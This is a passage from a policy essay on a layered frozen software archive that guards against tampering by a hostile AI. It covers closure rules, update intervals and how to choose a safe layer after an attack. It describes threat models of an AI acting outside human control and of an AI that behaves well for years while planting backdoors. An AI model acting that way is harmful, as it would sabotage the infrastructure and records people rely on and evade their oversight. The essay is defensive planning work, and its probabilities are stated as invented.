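**Keeping a frozen baseline with optional layers** lets people put off deciding how much to trust each addition until they may know more about the attack. But somebody then has to decide in an emergency, with parts that may not work together. Six layers that people can include or omit freely allow 64 combinations, too many to rehearse. If people normally use every layer up to a chosen date, that leaves seven combinations to rehearse.

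The layered policy is the best default because the baseline keeps most of the benefit of a freeze and requires little more than shelf space. It also lets custodians update different software at different intervals. A compiler can do enormous damage if someone has tampered with it, but it ages slowly because it isn't exposed to a network. With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and L = 200, its best update interval is about three years. A remote-login server is exposed as soon as people connect it, and with illustrative values of a = 2 and L = 50, its best interval is six months.

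### When to close the archive

Some events should stop imports regardless of the schedule. Custodians should write down in advance which events these are, because they will be under pressure to make exceptions during a crisis.

| Event | What to close | Who might notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Credible suspicion that an AI is acting outside human control | All imports, including files already in quarantine | The AI's developer, a company it attacks, or a government institute |
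| An attacker inside a supplier | That supplier's files, and anything built with its tools | The supplier, its customers or security researchers |
| An unexplained hash mismatch or change at the import station | All imports, until custodians have found the cause and rebuilt the station | The custodians |
| Outside researchers can no longer publish or communicate freely | All imports | Custodians who keep in regular contact with researchers in several countries |

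The people in the last column may be slow. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 12 days after the main attack began. An archive that imported software daily could have accepted a lot of it in that time. An archive that held new software for a year would have accepted nothing published during the attack, provided that closing the archive also stopped quarantined software from entering it.

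A closure generally comes in time if somebody detects the problem before the hold runs out. A one-year hold would have been long enough for SolarWinds but not for Flame. No closing rule can help against an AI that behaves well for years while it plants backdoors, because no event would trigger the rule.

A false alarm does little harm by comparison. In the model, stretching one interval from 12 months to 13 raises the yearly loss by less than 1%. One custodian should therefore be able to close the archive on suspicion alone, as with suspending a layer, but reopening it should require a quorum and a written explanation of what happened. A closure must never block restorations. Repeated alarms do more harm, because five years without an import would raise the loss from 1 to 2.6. If the archive has been closed for a year, the approvers should meet to decide whether the original reason still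 applies.

Vague warnings call for a narrower response than stopping all imports. After the December 2026 statements on cryptography, custodians could have stopped relying on P-256 signatures alone and asked suppliers to confirm hashes in person. The statements gave them no reason to stop importing altogether.

### Choosing a layer after an attack

People restoring from the archive will want the newest layer that the attacker did not reach. They may not know when the tampering began, but they can often narrow it down. A hostile AI must have begun tampering after its developer started training it and no later than the first confirmed incident, so any layer added between those dates may be compromised. Earlier models or human accomplices could have planted something sooner, but that is a different and probably smaller risk.

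Whether the AI could have altered a file depends on when the custodians received it. Suppose the AI's training began in March 2028 and the custodians hold each file for a year before sealing it in the archive. A layer sealed in February 2029 would contain only files received by February 2028, so the AI could not have altered them, even though the layer was sealed eleven months after training began.

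When the dates leave several candidate versions of the archive, people can compare the expected loss for each. The table is for a hypothetical recovery in 2030 and uses invented probabilities. Tampering adds 100 to the loss. Each year of the archive's age adds 3 if people must connect the machines soon, or 1 if they can keep them isolated.

| Newest layer used | Chance of tampering in it or an earlier layer | Expected loss if connected soon | Expected loss if isolated |
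|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2020 | 0% | 30 | 10 |
| 2022 | 1% | 25 | 9 |
| 2024 | 5% | 23 | 11 |
| 2026 | 20% | 32 | 24 |
| 2028 | 50% | 56 | 52 |

The 2024 layer is best for machines that people must connect soon, and the 2022 layer is best for machines that can stay isolated. The newest layer is the worst choice in both cases. The probabilities would be guesses in a real recovery too, so people should try several sets and prefer a layer that does reasonably well under all of them.

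They can also choose more than once. A waterworks could start its pumps with the 2022 layer on isolated machines and use those machines to examine the later layers. If it then needed a driver from 2026, its engineers could read the source code for that one driver and compile it with the 2022 compiler. Small steps like this take longer, but an engineer who brings in something bad will know which step to undo. Starting with the newest layer and working backwards is much riskier, because a backdoor could corrupt the machines and records people would use to find it.
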